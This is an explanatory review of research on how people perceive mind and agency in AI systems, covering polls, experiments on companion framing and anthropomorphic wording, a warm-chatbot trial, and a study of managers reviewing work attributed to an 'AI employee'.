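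More recent polling gives some reason to read the car's score that way. In an Economist/YouGov poll of 1,604 US adult citizens, taken between 29 May and 1 June 2026, three quarters considered AI incapable of making ethical decisions (Weimer, 2026, *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It*). In the Ladak study, every AI system scored below an ant on moral patiency, which the study measured by asking how wrong it would be to harm the entity and how much moral concern it deserves.

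### Who answers the survey?

Ladak and colleagues and Colombatto and colleagues both recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. Many psychologists use it because it is quick. Its "Representative Sample" option matches the population on only a few characteristics.

In late 2024 the AIMS researchers tested whether this matters. They gave the same questionnaire to their usual sample of 1,099 people, recruited by the polling company Ipsos, and to 1,510 people recruited through Prolific's representative-sample option. The two groups' answers differed significantly on 82 percent of the items.

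The Prolific group had much more experience with AI. Sixty-four percent of them had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29 percent of the Ipsos group, and 16 percent reported no experience with AI, compared with 48 percent. Yet they were less likely to say that sentient AI already exists (11 percent against 17) and much more likely to say that it doesn't (64 percent against 45). Slightly more of them thought that sentient AI is possible (41 percent against 35), so they weren't more sceptical about machines in general. People who know the technology seem more willing to give a definite answer about what exists now.

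The 82 percent figure is less alarming than it sounds, because even small differences can be statistically significant in samples this large. On the combined measure of mind perception, the Ipsos group averaged 45.6 and the Prolific group 40.6. This gap matters when estimating how many Americans hold a view, but it doesn't overturn the finding that people attribute more thinking than feeling to AI. It also can't explain the high consciousness figures, because Colombatto and colleagues found their 57 percent majority on Prolific, where people tend to see less mind in AI than the public does.

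Pauketat and colleagues adjusted for age, politics, experience with AI and other characteristics, but these did not account for the gap in mind perception. Adjusting for exposure to AI widened the gap, because people who read and watched more about AI tended to see more mind in it, and the Prolific group had more exposure. People who sign up for Prolific must differ from everyone else in some way the researchers did not measure.

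Colombatto and Fleming's 2024 survey found that the more often people used ChatGPT, the more consciousness they attributed to it. This seems to conflict with the sceptical answers from the experienced Prolific group, but both findings can be true. More experience can go with seeing more mind within a sample even if the most experienced sample sees less mind overall, because the samples can differ in other ways.

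It is less clear that use causes the attribution. Colombatto said in the university's announcement that "a conversation alone" can lead us to think that something very unlike us has a mind. Her survey could not show this, because people who already find chatbots humanlike may use them more. Ladak and colleagues cite better evidence, a study in which people rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after seeing its replies to three short prompts. This suggests that exposure increases attribution, at least for a few minutes. The study doesn't show whether the effect lasts through months of ordinary use, and people who use chatbots as companions may differ from other frequent users.

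### Are people seeing more mind in AI than they used to?

*AI and Consciousness* (2026) argues that the public is increasingly ready to see consciousness in current technology. The surveys that repeated the same questions give only mixed support. Pauketat writes in *2025 End of Year Summary* (2026) that AIMS respondents' perceptions of mind in AI rose significantly between 2021 and 2023. But the share who said that sentient AI exists barely changed, from 18.8 percent in 2023 to 17 percent in late 2024. On Colombatto's scale, the share who gave ChatGPT the lowest possible rating grew from 33 to 43 percent in 13 months. The later participants also did an advice task, but it is unlikely to explain the lower ratings, because those who did it before rating ChatGPT gave slightly higher ratings.

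The best evidence for a rise comes from *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025), which collected metaphors for AI and did not ask whether it has a mind. The researchers recruited about 1,000 Americans a month through Prolific between May 2023 and August 2024, with a few months missing. They asked each person to complete "AI is like" with the best metaphor for how AI works, and to give a reason. After discarding answers that looked as if a chatbot had written them, they had 11,790 metaphors and sorted most of them into 20 types.

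No single picture of AI dominated. The most common were a tool such as a calculator (10 percent), a brain (10 percent), a search engine (9 percent) and an assistant (8 percent). Friends made up 2 percent, gods 1 percent and thieves half a percent. Many people chose something that is neither clearly a tool nor clearly an agent, such as a mirror, a genie or a child.

Cheng and colleagues measured how humanlike each metaphor was by using a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". "AI is a teacher" counts as humanlike because "he is a teacher" is a much more likely sentence than "it is a teacher". By this measure, human-likeness rose by 34 percent over the period. Warmth, which they scored by how close a metaphor's meaning was to words such as "friendly", rose by 41 percent, while competence fell by 8 percent. Comparisons with teachers, friends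 and assistants became more common, while comparisons with computers and search engines became less common.

These scores measure the words people choose, which may not reflect what they believe about AI's mind. A participant who compared AI to a professor explained that "it always has the answer", a remark about usefulness. Another chose a human brain but added that AI "operates without emotions". The results on age also suggest that metaphors and beliefs can differ. Older Americans tended to use more humanlike metaphors, whereas in the Polish survey older people were slightly more sceptical about ChatGPT's consciousness. People could easily have started to talk about AI as an assistant because they had started to use it as one, without attributing any more feeling to it.

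All of these measurements of perceived mind are about two years old or older, and both the systems and the public's familiarity with them have changed since. According to Pew Research Center, 44 percent of US adults had heard a lot about AI chatbots by February 2026, up from 28 percent in August 2024. The Sentience Institute ran another wave of AIMS in 2025, but Pauketat gives no results from it.

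Some polls from 2026 instead measured views on what standing AI should have. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,585 people in early June. Of the registered voters, 77 percent said that AI should always be treated as a tool under human control, 11 percent said that advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood, and about 12 percent were not sure. Even among respondents under 30, only 21 percent favoured eventual rights. These answers don't show how many people see a mind in AI. A voter could suspect that a chatbot feels something and still want it treated as a tool, or could support rights for some future machine while being certain that today's chatbots feel nothing.

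## What makes people see an agent instead of a tool?

Surveys can show how much mind people see in AI systems, but not what would make them see more or less. To find out, researchers change one thing, such as how they describe a system or how the system talks, and check whether people's answers change. In one experiment, people attributed more mind to chatbots after watching a video, less than five minutes long, that presented chatbots as companions. In another, replacing humanlike wording with neutral wording in several pages of articles about AI made almost no difference to readers' opinions.

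### Machines, tools and companions

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) report the video experiment in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In November 2024 they recruited 470 US adults with little knowledge of AI and randomly assigned each person to watch no video or one of three videos about large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The videos had the same narrator, similar graphics and the same introduction to how the models learn from data. They differed mainly in one section, which the researchers modelled on Dennett's three stances.

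The machine video explained that a model produces text by predicting the next word. The tool video covered uses such as summarising a document and gave tips for getting good results. The companion video was about talking to a language model, which the narrator compared to "talking to a close friend who truly cares about you", according to *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions* (2025), an earlier paper on the same experiment.

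Participants then rated how capable language models are of 40 things, including doing computations, having intentions, feeling love and getting hungry. The scale ran from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). The companion group's average rating was 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. They gave higher ratings for cognitive capacities such as reasoning (5.00 against 4.47) and for capacities the researchers called emotional (2.15 against 1.62). Ratings for bodily capacities such as hunger hardly differed. The emotional capacities included having intentions and free will, so the video may have raised perceived agency as well as perceived feeling.

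A rating of 2.15 out of 7 is still low. The video seems to have made people less firm in denying that language models have feelings and intentions, but without persuading many that the models do. Participants simply repeating what they had just heard can't explain the effect, because it remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the companion video had mentioned. But people who have just watched a video about a caring friend can still guess which answers the researchers expect.

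The machine and tool videos did not lower the ratings, probably because most people already thought of language models in roughly these terms. But people trusted a model's output more after the tool video than after the companion video (4.77 against 4.31), so seeing more mind in a system evidently doesn't have to mean trusting it more. Both the tool and machine groups also felt more confident about using language models than people who saw no video.

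In August 2025 the researchers showed the same videos to a new sample of 604 people. The companion video again raised the ratings, by about as much as before. This time participants also answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. For each question they saw a reply from a fictitious AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's replies were wrong, and half contradicted themselves.

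The videos mostly didn't affect how much people relied on Theta, though Chen and colleagues had expected them to. Participants chose Theta's answer about 75 percent of the time, and the four groups ranged from 74 to 77 percent. The one exception was that people who had watched the machine video went along with self-contradictory replies less often, 57 percent of the time compared with 62 percent for participants as a whole.

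Beliefs about a system's mind may still affect reliance in some cases. Someone answering a trivia question has no reason to care whether Theta has intentions or feelings, but she might care a good deal if she were asking it whether to leave her husband. The study did not include questions of that kind.

### Does wording alone matter?

Two other experiments found no such effect. Stone, whose survey compared ChatGPT with infants and animals, also gave his 529 participants a news story that used either anthropomorphic language or a computational metaphor. The wording made no difference to how much mind they attributed to ChatGPT.

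Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, ran a larger test between January and May 2026. They edited published articles about language models and recommendation systems, which suggest what to watch on services such as Netflix, into two versions with the same facts. In the humanlike version, nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the neutral version refers to "the mechanisms behind them".

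The 718 participants answered questions about AI before and after reading these articles. The researchers used a statistical method that can provide evidence that an effect is absent, which an ordinary significance test cannot do. On 12 of the 13 outcomes, the evidence favoured no meaningful difference between the two versions. The evidence was inconclusive on the remaining outcome, whether AI will equal human teachers.

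Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe from AI and came away with a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Humanlike wording did not change people's opinions, even though this result shows that a single reading session could.

The results differ partly because Hou and colleagues asked about responsibility for harm, losing control of AI, jobs, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society, not about whether AI has a mind. A reader might come to believe that language models think without changing her view on any of these topics. Their closest measure of perceived mind was a writing task in which participants described a picture of someone talking to a chatbot. Participants who had read the humanlike articles about language models did not use more humanlike wording than those who had read the neutral ones. But Stone did ask about mental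 capacities, so his null result needs another explanation.

Length does not explain the difference. The articles in the Hou study were seven or eight pages long, and reading them probably took longer than watching a video of under five minutes. Vividness may matter more, because people are more likely to notice a narrator talking about a close friend than a change of verb.

Prior beliefs could also play a part. Stone asked about ChatGPT, which many people already had opinions about, while Chen and colleagues asked about language models in general and excluded people who knew much about AI. But if familiarity protected people from the companion message, we would expect the effect to have shrunk by August 2025, and it did not.

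The results probably differ because the companion video made new claims about the technology, while Hou and colleagues kept the facts the same and changed only the wording. The articles about catastrophe also made new claims and changed opinions. People also saw more mind in an AI when Pauketat and colleagues told them it was sentient. Wording may add little because readers put what they read into their own words. Heider and Simmel's students described triangles as fighting without being prompted, and someone who reads about a chatbot's "mechanisms" may still think of it as deciding things.

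Banks and Li's small experiment with the companion Jackie fits this explanation less well, since reading about Jackie's mind did not detectably change how much of a mind participants described it as having. But they all talked to Jackie before describing it, and the conversation may have mattered more than the reading.

A better test would vary the claims and the wording separately. Researchers could describe a caring companion in mechanical terms and a text predictor in humanlike ones, then ask participants about each system's mind and its effects on society. They could also test labels such as "AI employee", "servant" and "partner", which change the wording but also imply a role.

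### A short exchange with a chatbot

Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2026), in *Attributing Mind to Large Language Models*, studied what happens when people see a chatbot at work. One of the researchers describes their four experiments in a QOSHE column, *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (2026). Some participants read short examples of replies from models such as ChatGPT and Claude, while others talked to a model themselves. After this brief exposure, people tended to attribute more agency to the chatbot, and in some cases more experience.

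Reading examples sometimes had a larger effect than having a conversation. The column suggests that many people who talked to the chatbot asked it plain factual questions, as they would a search engine, and so saw little of the humour and creativity that the examples could show. This explanation is plausible, but it was offered after the fact. The researchers could have tested it by telling some participants to ask for facts and others to ask for jokes or stories.

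Chen and colleagues' follow-up gives some support to the idea that contact with a chatbot can make people see less mind in it, at least when they use it to look up facts and it does badly. Some participants rated language models before answering the trivia questions, and others afterwards. Among those who had seen the companion video, people who had already worked through Theta's replies gave lower ratings for cognitive capacities (5.41 against 5.83). The difference was similar after the tool video (4.79 against 5.33), but there was no clear difference across all the groups combined. Theta's replies were often wrong or contradictory, so participants had good reason to think less of its reasoning. Their ratings for emotional capacities did not change.

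Exposure to language models may also change what people think is special about humans. In his 2025 thesis, *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, Jacobs found that after such exposure people rated their own agency and experience more highly, but were less inclined to think these qualities were unique to humans.

### Feelings and self-reflection

In *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*, Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025) looked for the features of a chatbot's replies that make it seem more conscious. They chose 99 passages from conversations with Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, and scored each for eight features, such as empathy, fluency and logical reasoning. Then 123 people in South Korea, who knew that an AI had written the passages, rated how conscious it seemed in each one.

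Participants tended to give higher ratings to passages in which Claude reflected on its own inner states or expressed emotions, and lower ratings to passages that displayed a lot of knowledge. This may be because, as *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* suggests, people expect machines to compute and plan but regard feeling as a defining feature of humans. A reply about sadness would therefore seem less machine-like than one full of facts.

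However, people differed a good deal. The researchers sorted them into seven groups, including one that responded mainly to unexpected replies and another that found fluent replies less conscious. The eight features did not reliably predict the ratings given by 41 of the 123 participants.

Kang and colleagues also did not randomly vary the features. Passages where Claude reflects on itself probably cover different subjects from passages where it explains a fact, and the subject alone could affect the ratings. *AI and Consciousness* describes the causes of perceived AI consciousness as little studied.

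The best evidence on cues comes from a trial that varied them at random. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.1 model to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions were more likely to joke, express emotion, claim experiences of their own and show interest in the user. About 2,000 UK adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

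Each week, participants placed their AI on a 100-point scale from tool to friend. On average they still saw it as more of a tool, but those with warm versions placed it 14 points closer to a friend than those with cold ones. At the end of the trial, they also rated AI assistants in general. Those who had talked to warm versions rated assistants 11 points higher on how conscious they seem, but only 5 points higher on whether they actually are conscious or have feelings. This fits the evidence that people can react to a machine as though it had a mind while doubting that it has one.

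These figures compare warm versions with cold ones, so they probably overstate the difference between a warm chatbot and an ordinary one. The trial can't show which cue was responsible, since the warm versions had all of them. Participants were most likely to see the AI as a friend when it was moderately warm, but their belief that AI is actually conscious kept rising with warmth, so the chatbot that seems most conscious isn't necessarily the most appealing one.

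The researchers also randomly assigned the topic of conversation. AI seemed about 5 points more conscious to people who discussed their emotions and personal lives than to people who debated British politics. Giving the AI a memory of earlier conversations had a similar effect.

### Why do some people see more mind than others?

Chen and colleagues and Kirk and colleagues both assigned people at random, so we can be fairly confident that the companion video and the warm replies caused the changes they measured. It is much harder to explain why two people see different amounts of mind in the same chatbot. Researchers can't randomly assign people to be heavy users or to be lonely, so most of the evidence on this question is correlational.

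According to the column on Jacobs and colleagues' experiments, people with more previous exposure to chatbots attributed more mind to them, as did people who tend to anthropomorphise things in general. In the Korean study, people who knew more about language models thought AI consciousness more likely (a correlation of 0.34), as did people who used chatbots more often (0.31). It is unclear which causes which, as with the similar correlation in Colombatto and Fleming's survey. The four-week trial doesn't settle this because it randomly assigned the kind of chatbot people used, not how much they used it.

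The wish for company seems to matter too, as the three-factor theory of anthropomorphism predicts. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with the companion app Replika or to play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. People who more strongly wanted company and support saw the chatbot as more humanlike. This is also a correlation, because the researchers did not assign that wish. They cite an older experiment with better causal evidence, in which people told that they would probably end up alone attributed more mind to machines.

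Loneliness may affect perceived feeling more than perceived agency. In his thesis, Jacobs found that lonelier people attributed more experience to language models but not more agency, and that this depended on how much they had used the models before. That would make sense if lonely people want something that can care about them and are less interested in whether it can plan.

### How long do the effects last?

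Chen and colleagues measured only the immediate effect of one video. They repeated the experiment nine months later with new participants, so the results show that the video still worked in 2025, but not whether its effect lasted in people who watched it in 2024. Hou and colleagues also looked for changes only within a single session, and they acknowledge that humanlike wording could have an effect if people encounter it repeatedly.

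The longest-lasting effect comes from the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which participants had formed a view of their AI as a tool or a friend by the end of the first week, and that view stayed about the same for the rest of the month. In a separate study by the same researchers, 1,506 people talked to the AI only once. About a month later, those who had talked to a warm version were no more likely than the others to believe that AI is conscious.

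Kirk and colleagues conclude that it takes repeated conversations to change people's beliefs about AI in general. But the two studies also differed in when they measured those beliefs. The people who talked to the chatbot for four weeks answered the questions right after their last conversation, while the others answered a month after their single conversation. A single conversation may have changed people's beliefs for a few days, and the effect of four weeks of conversations may wear off too. To find out, researchers would need to ask the four-week group again after some time away from the chatbot.

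## Why do executives call AI systems coworkers, and what follows at work?

In spring 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review and the consulting firm BCG surveyed 2,102 people in 116 countries about AI in business. Seventy-six percent said they view agentic AI, meaning systems that can plan and act on their own, as more like a coworker than a tool. *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* (Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, 2025) reports this figure on its first page. More than a year after the survey, a commentary in Fortune (2026) repeated the figure and called the coworker language "directionally right".

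The report's main text states the result in one sentence and doesn't include the question or the answer options. The wording matters because "more like a coworker than a tool" is a comparison. An executive who thinks agentic AI is not much like either could still choose coworker if those were the only options.

Other answers in the survey suggest that respondents did not see today's systems as full colleagues. Only 10 percent agreed that AI systems have decision-making authority now, and 14 percent that they work independently of humans. The survey also asked about six roles AI might play in an organisation, including assistant, colleague and boss, and no more than 26 percent said it already plays any one of them. Only 35 percent of the organisations had adopted agentic AI, so many of the people who called it a coworker worked at organisations that didn't use it. They may have been thinking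 of the near future, since 35 percent of respondents expected AI to have decision-making authority within three years.

BCG also has an interest in the result. It sponsored the research, three of the report's five authors work there, and it sells companies advice on adopting AI. Executives who believe that AI agents don't fit the normal rules of management are more likely to want that advice. This is a good reason to want to see how the question was worded, though it doesn't make the figure wrong.

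Executives seem more open than their staff to calling AI a coworker. In a commissioned 2026 poll of office workers, 81 percent of executives said they would consider AI a coworker, compared with 39 percent of staff. People who would consider AI a coworker may not yet see it as one, so the gap between the groups is more informative than either figure.

Executives often mean something modest by "coworker". Vibhor Rastogi, who heads AI investments at Citi Ventures, told Ransbotham and colleagues that companies should treat agents like coworkers because they need training, coaching and supervision. Their report describes artificial colleagues that "we own like equipment but must supervise like people", and recommends an "HR for agents" function to recruit, evaluate and eventually retire them. This language attributes agency to the systems, because simple tools such as calculators don't need coaching.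 But it gives them no standing, since all of the coaching is for the company's benefit.

### Names, job titles and organisation charts

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) has the best data on what companies do, rather than what their executives say. The researchers surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, about a fifth of them executives. Thirty-one percent said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23 percent said their company lists AI agents on its organisation chart or on a "work chart" of who does what. The researchers recruited these managers through a business research firm, so the figures may not hold for companies in general.

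They illustrate the practice with an invented example, an AI employee called Heath Ledger. It has a job title, a place on the finance team's org chart and a monthly performance review. It reads invoices, matches them to purchase orders and drafts approval memos, and it can ask for a missing document without consulting anyone. But it cannot release a payment until a human manager signs off. Another company may call the same software a tool if it has no such formal role there.

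Real companies use similar language. An executive at a logistics firm told the researchers that its agent has a job description and performance targets, and is "technically an equivalent peer on your team". The bank BNY Mellon reports having "digital employees" that work on payments. Companies that talk this way often still describe AI as a tool. Among managers whose companies list agents on a chart, 76 percent said their organisation presents AI as a tool and 51 percent said it presents AI as a teammate, so at least a quarter reported both.

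Technology companies encourage calling AI systems coworkers. O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, reports that Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released products for managing teams of agents between April and June 2026, and that the marketing for many of them describes the agents as digital colleagues. In 2025 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, talked about workplaces of "digital humans".

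In summer 2024, the software company Lattice announced that it would give "digital workers" employee records and would onboard, train and manage them as it did people. It retreated after a backlash. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, connects the backlash with Lattice's decision to lay off 15 percent of its human staff. If she is right, critics may have objected less to the idea of an AI employee than to the contrast with how Lattice had treated its human employees.

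Calling an AI system a coworker implies that it has some agency, but not that it feels anything. Prominent AI executives disagree publicly about machine consciousness. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued in a 2025 essay that companies should not build AI that seems conscious, because people will believe that it is and start to campaign for its rights. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in 2026 that his company does not know whether its models are conscious and is open to the possibility. Both companies sell tools for managing teams of agents, so an executive's views on machine consciousness are a poor predictor of whether the company will market its software as a colleague.

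### Why do they do it?

Researchers and journalists have proposed several motives, but executives have confirmed few of them. Wiles and her co-authors write in a Harvard Business Review article that leaders assume treating AI as an employee will make it feel less foreign to workers or signal the company's ambitions to investors and customers. Matthew Kropp, a co-author and managing director at BCG, also told Rogelberg that managers hoped the practice would help employees accept the technology.

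These are researchers' descriptions of what leaders think, not statements by the leaders themselves, though they may well be accurate because the team interviewed managers. State of Brand's *New Data Proves Your 'AI Employee' Is Destroying Trust* (2026), an article on a marketing site, loses this distinction when it says that chief executives "loved the framing" because it signalled ambition to investors.

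When executives explain why they call AI systems coworkers, they tend to talk about organising work. Rastogi mentions supervision, and the logistics executive mentions a clear role and targets. Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, makes the fullest case for this view. He argues that if leaders give agents defined roles, clear limits and regular evaluations, as they would employees, they will find it easier to divide work between people and machines. He also expects employees to understand the agents better and adopt them more readily, and he wants humans to stay responsible for oversight. Leaders can do all of this without believing that an agent has a mind.

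Executives and vendors may also have less flattering motives. O'Donnell thinks that calling software an employee is convenient when something goes wrong. Vendors may also find it easier to charge a high price for a "digital employee" than for another software subscription. Both motives are plausible, but they are inferred from who would benefit, so we should have less confidence in them than in what executives have said on the record. Those statements are limited evidence too, because an executive who wanted to shift blame to software would be unlikely to tell an interviewer.

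### Alex, ALEX-3 and an AI tool

Wiles and colleagues also tested how calling an AI system an employee affects the people who check the work. In January 2026, about a week after the survey, they invited the managers to review five documents in 20 minutes. Human resources managers received job descriptions and finance managers received budget documents, all with errors that the researchers had planted. According to State of Brand, one job description required more than ten years of experience for an entry-level job, and one budget document projected lower costs while its spreadsheet showed higher ones.

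Managers in the same field saw the same documents, but the researchers randomly varied what they said about the author. One group read that they had drafted the documents themselves with an AI tool. Another read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who had reported to them for six months and appeared on the department's organisation chart. The last group read the same about Alex, a human employee. Of the 1,261 managers in the survey, 857 took part in the experiment, and the researchers analysed the 813 who passed an attention check.

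The main measure of accuracy, F1, combines recall, the share of the planted errors that a manager caught, with precision, the share of her flags that marked real errors. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum. If there are ten errors and she flags six passages, four of them correctly, her recall is 0.40, her precision is 0.67 and her F1 score is 0.50.

The researchers also asked the managers whether they wanted someone else to review the documents, and had them divide 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system and the company's leaders.

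Across all 813 managers, the AI employee label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. But it seemed to have a considerable effect on managers whose companies already list AI agents on their org charts. Each cell in the table gives the average for managers who read about an AI tool, followed by the difference for those who read about ALEX-3.

| Outcome | All managers | No AI agents on company's chart | AI agents on company's chart |
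|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1, from 0 to 1) | 0.48 (−0.004) | 0.49 (+0.015) | 0.44 (−0.069) |
| Asked for further review | 46% (+3 points) | 45% (−3 points) | 50% (+22 points) |
| Accountability given to self | 59% (−2 points) | 62% (+1 point) | 51% (−9 points) |
| Accountability given to AI system | 14% (+3 points) | 12% (+2 points) | 19% (+8 points) |

Among managers at companies with AI agents on the org chart, accuracy fell roughly 16 percent, from 0.44 to about 0.37. These managers also became much more likely to ask for another review, and they shifted some of the accountability from themselves to the AI.

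The managers did not treat ALEX-3 as they would a human subordinate. When they thought the human Alex had written the documents, their accuracy did not fall and they were no more likely to ask for another review. Wiles and colleagues conclude that an AI employee has a distinct position, in which managers delegate work to it as they would to a person but do not supervise it in the same way.

Wiles and colleagues argue that the label matters only at some companies because people have to find it credible. At a company with no AI agents on its chart, ALEX-3 is just a character in an experiment. A manager who already has a software "direct report" may recognise the situation and respond as she usually does. In Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, one manager says that when an agent called Kevin gets something wrong, people ask why Kevin made a mistake. This fits the evidence that a change of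 wording does little by itself, while a new claim about what a system is can change people's judgments. A company officially makes such a claim when it puts a system on its organisation chart.

In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles explains the change using the example of a spreadsheet. Someone who finds an error in her spreadsheet thinks she made a mistake, but if she starts calling the spreadsheet Steve, she may come to think Steve made it.

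It is less clear whether the managers saw a mind in ALEX-3, because the researchers did not ask. Even managers who read about an AI tool gave the "AI system" 14 percent of the accountability on average, and people can hold a thing accountable without seeing a mind in it, as when a driver blames her brakes for an accident. One manager told the researchers that when the AI makes a mistake "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology", which sounds more like blaming equipment than a colleague. However, *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that people hold a person more responsible when she is paired with an AI.

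### Were the managers passing the buck?

Kropp told Rogelberg that people who made the extra requests for review were shifting responsibility and creating work for their colleagues. Wiles similarly told HCAMag that managers were "kicking it down the road". They may be right, but the researchers' measure of these requests also allows a kinder interpretation.

Nearly every manager asked for another review when asking had no consequences, so the researchers added a reward and a penalty. Managers who asked gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. The average manager caught about 41 percent, so asking was often the right decision.

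Wiles and colleagues also calculated how often managers made the right decision, defined as asking for a review after checking the documents badly and not asking after checking them well. At companies with AI agents on the chart, managers who read about ALEX-3 got this right about 17 percentage points more often than those who read about an AI tool. Some of them may have realised that they had checked the documents poorly. An employer would prefer a good check, but it is better for a manager to recognise a bad one than to sign off anyway.

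### Where did 18 percent come from?

Many reports of the experiment gave a larger and simpler result. O'Donnell wrote that people caught 18 percent fewer errors when they thought the work came from an AI employee. BCG used the same figure in two notices about its researchers' articles, *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* and *How AI "Employees" Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026). Both notices referred to a study of more than 1,200 managers, but neither mentioned that the effect appeared only in a subgroup.

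The difference between 16 and 18 percent probably comes from the choice of measure. The 16 percent is the fall in F1, which also counts false alarms. Recall, the share of errors caught, fell by 7.1 points among managers at companies with agents on the chart. Those who read about an AI tool caught 37 to 39 percent of errors, depending on whether one adjusts for other differences between managers, so the drop is 18 or 19 percent. Nobody involved seems to have explained the 18 percent figure publicly, but if it comes from recall, "18 percent fewer errors" fairly describes the result in this subgroup. The managers who read about a tool caught a little under four errors in ten and the others caught about three, so even the more careful group missed most of them.

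Leaving out the null result is a more serious problem, because readers will conclude that the label affects managers in general. The omission began before journalists covered the findings. The opening of the Harvard Business Review article says only that humanising AI "can" reduce review quality, and BCG's notices drop even that qualification. A reporter who relied on these summaries could not have known that most managers were unaffected. State of Brand's excited coverage did say that the effects occurred among managers whose companies already list AI agents. Krass and HCAMag reported both results, as did The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026).

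Some coverage also presented correlations as effects of the experiment. Rogelberg wrote that participants in the AI employee group worried more about losing their jobs and had less trust in how their company would use AI. In the researchers' March draft, these attitudes were correlated with how a manager's own leaders talk about AI, which the researchers asked about but did not vary. They found no effect of the experiment on worry about job security.

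### How strong is the evidence?

The subgroup result comes from a small number of managers. If those who took part were as likely as those in the original survey to work at companies with AI agents on the chart, the subgroup had about 190 managers, or a little over 60 for each label. The difference between the two kinds of company is statistically significant at the 5 percent level for accuracy, and more clearly so for requests for review. For accountability it is significant only at the 10 percent level, so the shift of blame from manager to machine, which got much of the attention, is the least certain of the findings.

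It matters whether Wiles and her colleagues planned this comparison in advance, because researchers who look at enough subgroups will eventually find an effect in one of them by chance. The public part of their registration, Bedard et al. (2026), *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, does not mention organisation charts, and the detailed analysis plan they filed with it is not public. In their favour, they asked about charts in the first survey, before the experiment began, and had a theoretical reason to expect a difference.

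Companies also decided for themselves whether to put AI agents on their charts. Those that did were larger, and their respondents were more junior and used AI more often. Wiles and colleagues checked whether frequent AI use, company size or working in the technology industry could explain the result, and none produced the same pattern. They did not report a similar check for seniority, although 43 percent of respondents at these companies were managers rather than directors or executives, compared with 30 percent elsewhere.

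The descriptions also differed in more than the label. Some managers read that ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, while others read that they had "recently started using" an AI tool. Managers might reasonably check a new tool more carefully than a system that had been on the team for six months. The tool group also read that they had drafted the documents themselves, so they may have felt more responsible for them, whatever they thought about AI. An experiment that described the tool as also having been in use for six months, and changed only its title, would help to separate these explanations.

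Wiles and colleagues marked their March draft as preliminary. They published a newer version in July, which HCAMag reports has the same main results, with little change for most managers and a fall in accuracy of about 16 percent at companies with AI agents on the organisation chart. Both versions analyse the same experiment, so the July version is not a replication.

The experiment is weaker evidence than Kropp and colleagues suggest about whether executives get what they want from the label. They write that treating AI as an employee does not meaningfully increase people's intention to adopt it, but about 90 percent of the managers who read about an AI tool already wanted to adopt AI at work, which left little room for an increase. The label did make managers more comfortable with the idea of managing an AI employee, as executives hope. Fifty-eight percent of those who read about a tool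 said they would be comfortable doing so, and reading about ALEX-3 raised this by 11 points across the whole sample. Only about a third of those who read about a tool wanted to see an AI agent on the org chart. Krass quotes a manager who told the researchers, in effect, that putting an AI agent there is a good way to make people feel replaceable.

### Titles and authority

A job title is also a poor guide to how much power a system has. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) compares AI systems in healthcare, finance and management by asking who makes the decision and who answers for it. In healthcare, the systems were assistants. They flagged possible problems or suggested diagnoses, which clinicians were expected to evaluate and overrule when necessary. In management, some systems only made recommendations, but the organisation expected workers to follow them and justify any departure. The paper classes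 these systems as managers.

This suggests that workers' experience of a system may depend more on whether they can overrule it than on whether the company calls it a colleague. A human manager can reject everything ALEX-3 writes, even though it has a name and a place on the organization chart, while an unnamed scheduling program may in practice determine when people work.

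## Who is blamed when an AI system causes harm?

People can blame an AI system for harm without thinking that anyone owes it anything. In a November 2026 experiment, about a third of mock jurors put some of the fault on the AI system itself, although most participants thought that the AI systems they use feel no pain or pleasure. Under American law, an AI system can't be a defendant or pay damages, so its share of the blame has to go to someone else, who may be the company behind the system, the person using it or even the person it harmed.

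### How do people decide whom to blame?

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) proposed the path model of blame in *A Theory of Blame*. In this model, people who see that something has gone wrong ask whether an agent caused it and, if so, whether the agent did it on purpose. If so, they consider the agent's reasons, and a good reason reduces the blame. If not, they ask whether the agent should have prevented it (obligation) and could have (capacity). The steps build on one another, as Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) explained in an earlier version, so intention is irrelevant if no agent caused the event.

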